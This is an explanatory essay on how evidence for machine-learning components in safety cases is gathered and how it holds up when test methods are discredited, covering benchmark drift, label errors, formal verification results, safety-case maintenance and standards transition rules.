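In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, but models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

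Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that the models failed to generalize even to this small difference. Reuse of the old test sets did not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. Models may come to fit a test set's quirks if thousands of researchers keep whatever scores well on it, but the models that did best on the old sets also did best on the new ones, by an even larger margin.

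This was fairly reassuring for researchers, who mainly want to know which model is better, but it helps less with a safety case, which relies on the score itself. If a detector must find 95% of stop signs and its score falls to 85%, it doesn't help much that it would still beat its rivals.

Larger differences in the data can cause larger drops. One traffic-sign classifier in the verification competition scores 96.45% on German signs, the kind it was trained on, 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese signs. These drops occur even though its developers removed the sign types that the countries do not share. The National Academies describe the same problem in medicine, where developers train an imaging system on data from a university hospital and then install it in a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

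Labels can also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. With 3.3% of labels wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 96.7%, so such a test set cannot show whether a component meets a 99% requirement. Object detection allows more kinds of labeling error, because annotators must draw a box around each object as well as name it.

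Overlap between training and test data inflates a model's test score. In *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2020), Barz and Denzler found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 had duplicates or near-duplicates among the training images. Researchers had been using both datasets for about ten years by then.

Recht and colleagues found little harm from test-set reuse, but it can do harm when one developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its language models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true quality. A developer who tests 27 versions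 of a pedestrian detector on one "independent" test set and puts the best score in the safety case can overstate the detector's performance in the same way.

### Proofs that used to cost too much

Formal verification used to require too much computation for most networks, but it has become practical for some of them.

A verification tool tries to prove that no small change to a photograph will alter a network's answer. It treats all the possible changes as a single region and calculates, layer by layer, limits within which the network's output must stay. If every output within those limits gives the same answer, the proof is complete. If the limits are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. It also searches for a counterexample, a changed photograph that does alter the answer. If it runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, the result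 is inconclusive.

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision, was an early target for verification. When researchers first tried to verify the networks, questions took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The table shows how the overall winner did on a selection of the networks.

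| Networks | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 36, all with counterexamples |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
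| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The National Academies wrote in 2025 that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The VGG-16 result consists of 18 proofs, each about small changes to one photograph. It gives no assurance about other photographs, so it does not contradict that statement.

A network's size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet the competition's winner could not answer more than a third of the questions about them. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use more complicated operations, which makes tight limits harder to calculate. The competition's versions have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

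Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One recent network of this kind in the competition classified 83.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the tool could prove for 66% of the images that very small changes would not alter the network's answer. For changes four times as large, the figures for a similar network were 57% and 35%. Even with 1,000 seconds per question, the winning tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about these networks.

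Verification is most useful today for small networks that read a modest number of sensor values. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that estimate a component's remaining life. The 62 verification questions about these networks include whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings are slightly off and whether it stays in an expected range under given conditions. Seven tools answered all of them. A developer of such a network could once have justified leaving out formal verification because of its cost, but that justification no longer holds.

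The tools can be wrong. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. An unfinished newcomer gave 955 incorrect answers, largely because of a last-minute bug, but the fourth-placed tool gave 94 and the winner gave one. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than any other tool. However, the set's creators had removed most images with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof there would rarely be detected, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Its perfect score needs independent checking before anybody relies on it.

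The organisers have also changed how they check answers. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, to allow for rounding errors, so one tool could prove a property that another refuted and both could count as correct. In 2026 they stopped allowing this tolerance for inputs. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

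### New kinds of model

A method can also fail because developers apply it to something it wasn't designed for. Engineers have long supported safety claims for conventional parts by counting failures in service and estimating a single failure rate. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that this is "rarely adequate" for ML components, whose performance depends strongly on the situation. For example, suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in heavy rain, and 2% of the pedestrians in the records were in heavy rain. The overall miss rate is about 1.4%, which looks acceptable even though the detector is dangerous in heavy rain.

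Their remedy is to divide the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night with high wind, and keep a separate estimate for each. They also calculate how uncertain each estimate is:

u = W / (n + W)

where n is the number of observations in that situation and W is a constant, usually 2 when the only outcomes are success and failure. With 8 observations the uncertainty is 0.2, and with 1,998 it is 0.001, so the developer can see where data are lacking. They tried this on a recent object detector trained on driving images, and it revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single rate concealed. The method still assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, which depends on the developer dividing up the domain sensibly.

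Testers can score the boxes that a pedestrian detector draws, but an end-to-end driving model may not draw any, because it goes straight from camera images to steering commands or a planned path. A common substitute is to replay recorded drives and measure how far the model's choices differ from the human driver's.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) tested this substitute by comparing models' error on recordings with how well they drove in a simulator. Two models with the same error could differ greatly in how well they drove. In a recording, a small steering mistake has no consequences because the next image is the same whatever the model does. On a road, the mistake moves the car, and the model has to handle a view that the human driver never had.

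In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai and colleagues built a simple model that received no camera images, only information such as the car's speed and recent path. On a popular set of recorded drives, it predicted the driver's path about as accurately as models that used cameras, although those models did better on predicted collisions. A good path score therefore does not show that a model uses information about its surroundings. Developers can avoid this problem by letting the model drive in a simulator, but their safety case then depends much more on how realistic the simulator is.

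Foundation models, which companies train on very large general datasets for others to adapt to many uses, undermine held-out testing in another way. A developer can show that test data are independent only if it knows what the model was trained on, and a developer that bought the model from another company may not be able to find out.

Verification has so far mostly avoided checking these models directly. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns chatbots that must recognise requests for medical advice or questions about whether they are human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters reads the list. The tools verify only the classifier, checking that it gives the right answer everywhere in a region that contains a sentence and a collection of paraphrases. The winner settled all 1,080 questions, and in 662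 of them it found a point in the region where the classifier was wrong. Even where it proved the classifier right, a new paraphrase could fall outside the region, because the proof does not cover the language model.

### Which of these changes are slowing down?

Weak robustness tests seem to be less of a problem where the question has stayed the same for years. For small changes to images, researchers now have a shared test and a public ranking, so an inflated claim is easier to spot than it was in 2018. The evidence that the problem has eased is indirect, since the plateau near 70% on RobustBench may only mean that the task is hard. There is no sign of easing for language models, where the 2025 results look much like those for image classifiers seven years earlier.

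Coverage measures are still changing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, cites newer measures such as HashC and HeatC, and the strongest criticism of neural coverage appeared only in 2026. Critics have become clearer about what a good measure needs, but researchers will have trouble showing that any new measure is better than the old ones until somebody assembles a collection of real faults.

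Researchers can permanently fix some data problems, such as wrong labels and duplicates. The drop in performance on new data is more persistent because roads, patients and cameras keep changing, and the National Academies still treated it as a central difficulty in 2025. I expect developers would keep replacing test sets even if every label were perfect.

Formal verification is still advancing, but its pace is hard to measure because the question sets used in competitions change from year to year. The organisers are only now considering questions designed to track progress over time. In 2026, the winning tool answered every question in 13 of the 24 sets in the main track. New tools may also appear faster than before. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, mostly by having the AI model Claude write the code. It answered 3,108 questions in the main track, compared with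 the winner's 3,164, and gave no incorrect answers.

Change in the models shows the least sign of slowing, and it can bring back the other problems. Language models brought back weak robustness tests, and end-to-end driving introduced a measure that did not track what it was meant to. A developer with a small, fixed network that reads a few sensors can expect the methods to change fairly slowly, mostly as proofs become easier to compute. A developer who builds on a foundation model or an end-to-end driving model should expect some of today's methods to lose credibility while the system is still in service.

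## What does a changed list do to an existing safety case?

When a committee revises its list of accepted methods, it can change only the reasons for treating a test result as evidence of safety. The pedestrian detector in a car already on the road keeps its settings, and if it found 99% of the pedestrians in last year's held-out test, that is still true.

### The result and the reason for trusting it

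Bloomfield and Rushby separate a test result from its interpretation in an example based on nuclear safety systems. An analyst has a report on a series of random tests and wants to claim a certain probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when it is needed. The first draft of the argument goes from the report to the claim in a single step. The analyst then notices that this step both extracts a fact from the report and interprets it with a statistical model. In the second draft, the report establishes only that the system passed N tests, and a separate step derives the probability from that fact. This second step depends on a side claim, a condition that must hold for the step to work. Here, the condition is that the statistical model is valid and the analyst applied it correctly.

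The separation also exposes a flaw in how the fact is worded. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count, so the analyst changes the wording to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

If researchers lose confidence in the statistical model, the system will still have passed its tests, but the side claim will be in doubt. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) uses "justification" for the explanation of why a theory is acceptable in the circumstances.

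How much a new list weakens a safety case therefore depends on how the developer justified the method. A justification that relies only on the standard listing the method fails once the committee removes it. If the developer explained why the method suits this detector and these roads, that reasoning still supports the case, even though the standard no longer endorses the method.

### Five kinds of change

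A committee may drop a method that researchers have discredited, add a stronger method for a claim the safety case already supports, add a method for a hazard the case never addressed, permit an alternative method, or reorganise the wording. One new edition can include all of these changes.

Discrediting a method does the most direct harm. Suppose the detector's safety case cites 95% neuron coverage as evidence of sufficient testing, and engineers once thought a well-tested detector would reach this figure with probability 0.9 and a poorly tested one with probability 0.3. On the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, the evidence then had weight (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. Later experiments would be an undercutting defeater if they persuaded the engineers that a poorly tested detector would reach the figure with probability 0.85, because the weight would fall to about 0.03.

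Sometimes a committee only narrows the range of systems for which it accepts a method. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether each outcome is correct, that engineers validated on the previous version of a system, before its requirements changed slightly. That validation is no evidence of how the oracle handles the changed requirements unless engineers know more about how the oracle works. Similarly, if a committee decides that a robustness test is sound for image classifiers but not for end-to-end driving models, a developer who used it on both loses only the evidence about the driving model.

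When a committee adds a stronger method for the same claim, the old result is usually as strong as evidence as it was before. The addition affects the developer's explanation for choosing the old method, which may have been that the stronger one cost too much. It also raises a new doubt about whether the stronger method would find failures that the old one missed. If it finds any in this system, they are rebutting defeaters. If it routinely finds them in other systems that passed the old test, as stronger attacks did with published defences against adversarial examples, the committee has in effect discredited the old test, even if that test stays on the list.

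A method for a hazard that the case never addressed leaves all the existing evidence intact and opens a gap in the argument. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, state the condition precisely. Suppose the claim is that a property P holds for every situation x in a set S. The developer divides the situations into groups X₁ to Xₙ and shows that P holds in each group. The argument is sound only if the groups cover everything:

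S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

If the new edition includes tests with clothing printed with patterns meant to fool cameras, and no group includes such clothing, the condition is no longer met. The evidence for each group is as strong as before, but the groups together no longer establish the claim. The developer can add a group for this clothing, with its own evidence, show that the hazard cannot arise in the operating domain, or narrow the claim.

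Accepting an alternative method normally doesn't affect existing safety cases, because a case built on the old method still conforms. A developer who had already used the alternative and defended it at length can shorten that defence. But if a case relies on the claim that no accepted alternative exists, that claim becomes false, and any argument that depends on it needs to be reviewed.

If a safety case cites a row that the committee has moved, an assessor may be unable to find the requirement that the evidence is meant to satisfy. Fixing the references is clerical, but someone has to compare the old and new text closely, because a committee can change a requirement's meaning while moving it.

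Committees do not label their changes with these categories. When the drafters of IEC 61508 mark a technique "Not Used", a developer who relied on it needs to know whether the drafters found it unsound or merely obsolete, but can't tell from that entry alone.

### Defeaters and reusable arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework provides a way to handle such doubts. Under it, a safety case should be indefeasible, which means that its developers have looked for every credible reason to doubt it and no remaining doubt would change the conclusion. Some doubts can remain unresolved, as long as the developers have examined them and made a conscious decision about them. A case fails this standard if there may be doubts that nobody has looked for, or if known doubts have not been dealt with.

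A committee's new list can weaken an existing safety case, whether the developer hasn't read the list or has read it and done nothing. The developer can restore the case by writing the change down as a defeater (a specific reason the argument might fail), such as "unless artificial fog differs from real fog in ways that matter to the detector", and then answering it. Analysis may show that the doubt is unfounded. Otherwise the developer has to change the system or the argument, or accept a small remaining doubt and record why.

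The framework does not specify how small is small enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for the weight of evidence, so practitioners have to propose one that fits the system and the risks of deploying it. Two developers could therefore follow the framework correctly and still respond differently to the same change.

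Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend taking common reasoning out of individual cases. Developers often work out a theory of sound testing while writing a particular case. If they wrote it separately, experts could review it thoroughly and other cases could reuse it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines these theories as reusable templates that a developer fills in to create part of a concrete case. Shared theories would make safety cases much easier to update when methods change. If 20 cases refer to one theory of fog testing, engineers can correct it once and know which cases to revisit. But a mistake in the shared theory would weaken all 20 cases, which would look like independent successes until somebody noticed.

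Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates of this kind for autonomous vehicles that contain ML. They did the work at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, for the UK's defence research laboratory. In one template, a test report supports a claim only together with a second claim that the report is trustworthy. The developer may break this second claim down into relevance, consistency and traceability. They warn that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive", and suggest that if all of a developer's evidence is trustworthy for the same reasons, the developer should argue this once for the whole case.

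Another of their templates concerns change. It divides the claim that the system is safe into two parts, that it meets its requirements at deployment and that it will keep meeting them. To support the second part, the developer has to show that it has a process for noticing changes, agreeing on a response and carrying it out correctly. These changes include new standards, best practice and techniques. Under this template, a developer who never checks whether its validation methods are still sound has a gap in its safety case even before any method fails.

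Bloomfield and colleagues call for an immediate response to component failures and attacks, a medium-term response to security updates, and a long-term response to regulatory changes. These categories suit ML research badly, because a paper can discredit a test years before any committee acts. A developer who looks for new methods only when a standard changes may rely on a discredited test for most of the time between editions of the standard.

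### Do listed techniques deserve the trust?

Some researchers doubt that a technique's place on a list was ever good evidence that it works. Developers often argue, at least implicitly, that safety-critical software is fit for use because it conforms to a standard such as IEC 61508. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report that there is little compelling evidence that such standards work, and rarely definitive evidence for the individual techniques in them. They therefore regard using the software as an experiment, which is unplanned if nobody collects suitable data.

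If they are right, a developer might wonder why a new list should matter, since a committee that had no good evidence for adding a technique may also have had none for removing it.

Graydon and Holloway are not convinced by defenders of standards who cite the safety record of industries such as aviation, because the careful developers who conform to standards might have built safe software anyway. Nobody has measured the correlation between conformance and safety, and measuring it would be hard, because accidents are rare, industries have used several editions of the standards, and some assessors are more lenient than others. Even a standard that worked for older systems may not work for more complex and autonomous ones.

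*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014), a contribution to the same debate, explains why direct evidence is so scarce. Safety-critical software has to be so good that engineers expect to find no faults after building it and no failures in service, so nobody can compare standards by counting either. Rushby instead proposes testing the theory that following a standard gives assessors some confidence that the software is free of faults, and that they can use this confidence to cautiously predict how long it will run without failing. This is a plan for getting evidence, so the original complaint still stands for now.

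Another defence of lists is that they draw on the judgement of many people. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* accepts that a safety case written for one system could provide stronger assurance than a standard, at lower cost. But it suggests that the social process that produces standards, and the skills that develop around them, may support a system better than a standalone safety case. It cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found that its safety case was worthless. A developer that ignores lists and relies entirely on its own reasoning also risks writing a worthless safety case.

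It also matters what a committee hoped a technique would achieve. Graydon and Holloway identify four things that people may mean when they say that a standard works:

- it limits the uncertainty about how the software will behave
- it prevents particular mistakes
- it makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out
- it gives certifiers leverage to demand improvements

A safety case loses little if a committee drops a technique that the case used but the committee had listed mainly for its educational value, whereas dropping one listed to limit uncertainty affects the argument directly. A technique aimed at a particular mistake can become irrelevant when technology changes. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a ban on most backward jumps in a program, which may have helped assembly-language programmers but makes no sense for most modern languages.

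Their argument is also a reason not to abandon old methods hastily. They warn that if nobody knows why a standard works, a change that looks harmless may disrupt whatever was keeping people safe. For example, a developer who replaces held-out testing with a newer method might also stop collecting fresh photographs every year, which may have been the more valuable part of the old method.

The objection has less force for well-studied ML methods. Researchers can attack or damage a network thousands of times with little effort, and they have done so to study neuron coverage and robustness tests. If a committee removes a method because of such experiments, developers should give the removal as much weight as the experiments justify. If the committee gives no reason, the removal reflects its members' judgement, which is a good reason to investigate but a weak one to discard evidence. Either way,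 a safety case that cites the experiments will be easier to maintain than one that cites only the list.

### Tracing a change through the case

Safety cases are often long, and the dependencies between their parts are hard to see. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* draws on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who had trouble recognising which changes mattered and following their indirect effects. Assumptions often went unrecorded, so working out the impact of a change took considerable investigation.

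Their method uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which labelled links join boxes for claims, evidence and background information. In one of their examples, which is similar to a changed list, a safety argument uses the nuclear safety principles of the Health and Safety Executive, a British regulator, as its context. If the regulator revises the principles, the engineer puts a cross over that context box, and every claim that depends on it comes into question.

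To do this quickly, a developer needs to know what lies behind each piece of evidence. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, worked on this problem with a colleague at the University of York. They propose attaching four tags to each item:

- its version number
- a list of the inputs that produced it, with their versions
- the stage of development it comes from
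- the clause of the standard that called for it

The table shows how a developer might tag four items for the pedestrian detector. It omits the stage of development, and the standard and its clause numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Inputs | Clause | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, version 3 | Detector 2.1, photographs 5.0 | 4.1 | The detector finds pedestrians throughout the operating domain |
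| Fog test, version 2 | Detector 2.1, photographs 5.0, fog software 1.0 | 4.2 | The detector works in fog up to a stated limit |
| Neuron-coverage report, version 1 | Detector 2.1, photographs 5.0 | None | The tests exercised the detector enough |
| Simulator runs, version 4 | Detector 2.1, simulator 6.2 | 5.1 | The car stops in time |

Suppose the committee publishes a new edition. Clause 4.2 now requires developers to show that artificial fog resembles real fog. Clause 5.1 becomes 5.3, but its wording stays the same. A new clause, 4.4, requires tests with patterned clothing. The developer's engineers have also read the research on neuron coverage.

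The developer starts by searching the tags for each changed clause. Clause 4.2 leads to the fog test and clause 5.1 to the simulator runs. No evidence is tagged with clause 4.4, which may mean the case has a gap, so the developer has to go through the new edition's full list of clauses as well. The search also misses the neuron-coverage report, since no clause called for it. This will be common under documents such as ISO/PAS 8800, which leave the choice of method to the developer. A fifth tag naming the method and the source that recommended it would solve this.

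The developer then classifies each change. In this example, the move to clause 5.3 is a reorganisation, clause 4.4 concerns a new hazard, and the research discredits neuron coverage. The new wording of clause 4.2 casts doubt on the side claim that artificial fog is a good stand-in for real fog, but does not show that the claim is false.

Then the developer follows the links upwards. In Kelly and McDermid's method, a challenge to a piece of evidence extends to every claim that relies on it, and a challenge to a piece of context extends to every claim made within that context. If the developer followed every link mechanically, almost any change would reach the top claim that the car is safe. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review, found that published methods tend to mark too much of a case as affected. To avoid this, the developer can reassess each claim on the way up and stop at the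 first one that its remaining evidence supports well enough. For example, the claim that the tests were sufficient might still hold without neuron coverage if the developer has good records of which weather, lighting and road types the tests included.

Rough numbers can help show how far a weakness spreads. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if several independent claims together guarantee a larger one, confidence in the larger claim is the product of the confidence in each. With ten claims at 0.99, it is about 0.90. If confidence in one of them drops to 0.8, the product falls to about 0.73, and adding more evidence for the other nine would hardly help.

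For each affected item, the developer has to keep it, redo it or argue for it differently. In the example, the held-out test stays, and the simulator runs need only a new clause number. The developer can drop the neuron-coverage report from the argument and rely on the other records. For the fog test, the developer might photograph a few hundred pedestrians in real fog and compare the detector's results with those for artificial fog of the same thickness. If the results agree, the old result stands with a better justification. Otherwise the developer needs a new fog test and perhaps a lower limit. A lower limit could affect other parts of the case, for example if the car uses it to decide when to slow down. Jaradat and Graydon suggest that tools could find such indirect effects by also recording the inputs of each input.

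Kelly and McDermid call the work up to this point the damage phase and the repairs the recovery phase, and they warn that a repair may cause new damage. Suppose the new fog test goes so badly that the developer retrains the detector, which becomes version 2.2. Jaradat and Graydon describe a simple check for this situation. If the inputs of an item are

m = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}

where each a is an input and each v its version, then the item is out of date whenever some aᵢ now has a version later than vᵢ. Every item in the table lists detector 2.1, so a single retraining makes all of them out of date. This is why a change of method can become so expensive. Checking the fog software might take a few weeks, while retraining the detector means repeating nearly all the testing.

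The same check could cover changes of method if the developer listed the standard, or the method itself, as an input and treated each new edition as a new version. Jaradat and Graydon do not propose this. They wanted the clause tag mainly for changes that alter a requirement's integrity level, and they say they had not yet thought such analyses through. They illustrated the approach on a system that estimates fuel levels in heavy vehicles. In their example, engineers simplify the software design, and the check shows that an earlier analysis relates to the old design. They had not built or tested a tool.

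Finally, the developer records each decision and the reasons for it, including decisions to do nothing. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard form for this in *Defeater Cards*. For the fog test, the card would identify the claim in doubt, describe the doubt and its source, rate its severity, state its assessors' expertise, and set out the response and any remaining risk. The card also has a field for the event that triggers the doubt, which may be in the future. Gohar and colleagues mention anticipated regulatory changes, so a developer could open a card as soon as a committee circulates a draft and return to it when the final text appears.

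Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a drone and on a molecular device that could deliver drugs, but they have not yet studied how other engineers use them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. A new edition would make this easy, because a developer could fill in 40 cards about renumbered clauses and look thorough without mentioning that its main robustness test is no longer credible.

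### What software can do

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) automated part of this process for a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. A safety case for one factory may not hold in another with narrower corridors or faster vehicles. The researchers therefore expressed evidence and assumptions as measurable quantities or logical formulas, labelled each with tags such as "braking distance" or "false positive", and stored everything in a database.

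One formula expresses the claim that braking for an object that isn't there is a nuisance and not a danger. Slightly simplified, the formula means that if the vehicle behind keeps at least its own maximum braking distance, it will not hit the factory vehicle while that vehicle stops. If the factory then buys faster vehicles, an engineer can search for "braking distance", find the formula and check whether it still holds with the new figures.

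Cheng and colleagues describe three levels of difficulty in updating a safety case. If all the evidence remains valid, the engineer only updates the stored figures. If some of it is no longer valid, the engineer tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the structure of the argument no longer fits, people have to rewrite the argument. This would happen if the developer replaced a component that draws boxes around objects with one that labels every pixel, because the two make different kinds of mistake. Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that highlights invalid evidence in red, but did not report how accurate it was or how much time it saved.

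They list changes in regulations among the events that should start an analysis, but their automatic checks would miss a discredited method. Suppose one stored condition is that neuron coverage exceeds 90%, and the detector's coverage is 95%. If researchers then show that neuron coverage means little, the condition is still met, so the software continues to mark the evidence as valid. An engineer could search the tags for "neuron coverage" to find every claim that relies on it, but the software would not start that search automatically.

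Most other work shares this limitation because it was written for changes to the system. According to *Safety Case Maintenance*, published methods cover only a few kinds of system change, and companies still maintain safety cases by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes.

Newer tools make some steps easier. Murphy and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, wrote software that works out which parts of a safety case an engineer must revise after a change. It handles a whole family of related products at once, and they demonstrated it on a family of medical devices. This could save a manufacturer a lot of work, because a product with n optional features can have up to 2ⁿ versions. One of their examples also shows how to prepare for changes of method. To support a claim by model checking, a technique that examines every state a model can reach, the argument must establish that the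 engineers stated the property correctly, that the check found no violations, and that a successful check rules violations out. The last of these is a claim about the method, with its own box in the diagram and its own supporting evidence, so if researchers found a flaw in model checking, the engineer would know to mark that box as challenged.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. Whenever an engineer saves a changed set of safety properties, the tool reruns a model checker and regenerates that part of the safety case. This prevents copying errors but doesn't help when the method itself is in doubt. Two parts of the team's wider plan would help more in that case. Engineers tag each claim with the estimated cost of producing its evidence again,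 and after a change they sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. A developer facing a new edition could use the costs to plan the work, and "uncertain" is the right label for most evidence whose method is in doubt. So far, the team has built only the part of the plan for use during design.

A dynamic safety case adjusts confidence in its claims while the system is running. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulator with a traffic cone detector. In design tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method converts these counts into three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true (0.9558), disbelief (0.0434) and uncertainty (0.0008). In operation, software checks whether the detector misses too large a share of the cones within a certain distance. If it does,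 the method immediately lowers confidence by moving belief into disbelief. Periods without such violations raise confidence gradually.

When a method loses credibility, belief should turn into uncertainty rather than disbelief, because nobody has learned that the detector is worse. Herd and Heinemann similarly add uncertainty to the test result to allow for doubts about dataset quality. If engineers halved the weight they gave the cone test, for example, belief would fall to about 0.48, disbelief would fall to 0.02, and uncertainty would rise to 0.50. The estimated probability of success, which counts half of the uncertainty as success, would drop from 0.96 to 0.73. Good performance on the road could then restore confidence, if the operational check did not depend on the discredited method.

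The factor of one half is a guess, and such numbers generally deserve caution. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that all could produce implausible results.

Older safety cases may run to hundreds of pages without any tags. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives language models formal rules for reviewing safety cases and has a person check the results. A developer could similarly use a model to read an old case, list every method it relies on and suggest tags. If the model missed a method, nobody would think to check the claims that rest on it, so a person should compare the list with the test reports.

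Tagging a safety case, however thoroughly, helps only its owner. Lee and colleagues propose a registry where oversight bodies would store approved safety cases for AI systems, compare them and track changes to them. If the entries also recorded validation methods, a regulator that learned of a flaw in one method could find all the systems that depend on it in a single search, instead of asking each developer separately.

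## When does a new edition apply to a system already approved?

A developer can trace a new edition through its safety case to find which evidence is in doubt. Transition rules determine whether anyone can require the developer to act on those findings, and they differ a great deal between industries. Some set a date after which the old edition is no longer accepted. Others apply the new edition to an approved system only when its developer modifies it. Most of these rules predate components that a developer may retrain every month, and they give odd results when applied to such components.

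### Rules that set a date

UL 4600 follows a loose version of the first approach. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial page updated in September 2021 by one of the standard's principal contributors, the voting committee tries to make changes sparingly and consider backward compatibility because too-frequent updates could cause churn in safety cases. Under the standard, a developer can also use an older version during a "reasonable transition period" and still claim conformance.

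"Reasonable" does not specify a length of time. A developer and its assessor could agree on three months for a revision that needs only new paperwork and two years for one that needs new road tests, which a fixed date would not allow. But another assessor might accept five years for the same revision, and few people would notice the difference because UL 4600 assessments are private.

The machinery industry has a fixed transition period. EN ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, such as the circuit that stops a press when somebody opens the guard. ISO published the fourth edition in 2023. In its guide *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) expected a three-year transition before the European version became binding. Manufacturers can still meet EU machinery law without following the standard, but following a harmonised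 standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, gives them a presumption that the machine complies. After the transition, only the new edition provides this presumption.

Three years is generous for some of the changes and possibly tight for others. The committee renamed the main reliability measure without altering it technically, and moved the validation requirements from part 2 into part 1 with their content largely unchanged. The previous edition also let designers use a simplified method for certain mechanical, hydraulic and pneumatic parts that lacked reliability data, if they could show that the components were proven in use. The new edition accepts only "well-tried" components for this method. A designer affected only by the new name has to correct some documents, while one who relied on service records has to find different parts or different data in the same three years.

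A fixed date gives manufacturers time to plan and ensures that old evidence does not count forever. But the length of the transition does not depend on how serious the flaw in the old method is. If a committee dropped a robustness test because it missed dangerous failures, new products could still rely on that test for three more years. The new edition of EN ISO 13849-1 avoids this problem for ML because its software section contains no specific requirements for AI. A company that uses a camera and a neural network to keep people away from a robot therefore has a deadline for the rest of the system but not for the neural network, whose validation is most in doubt.

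### Certificates that last until the product changes

For many electrical products, the date matters only if the manufacturer changes something. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2019), from a company that tests and certifies products, explains how it would handle a revision of UL 867, the standard for electrostatic air cleaners. UL had revised the text on 7 August 2018, adding many tests and a set of requirements for remotely operated models. Intertek set 7 August 2020 as the effective date and divided products into groups:

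- Products that already had a certificate needed no action, unless the manufacturer modified them after the effective date.
- Intertek would test new products against the revised text immediately.
- An applicant could ask in writing for a test against the old text, but Intertek would withdraw the listing on the effective date unless it had found that the product met the new requirements.

Suppose one manufacturer certified an air cleaner in 2017 and another certified a similar one to the same text in January 2020. The first cleaner could stay on sale for years without the added tests, while the second would lose its listing after seven months. This difference, which has nothing to do with safety, presumably exists to stop companies from getting a lasting certificate on easier terms between publication and the effective date.

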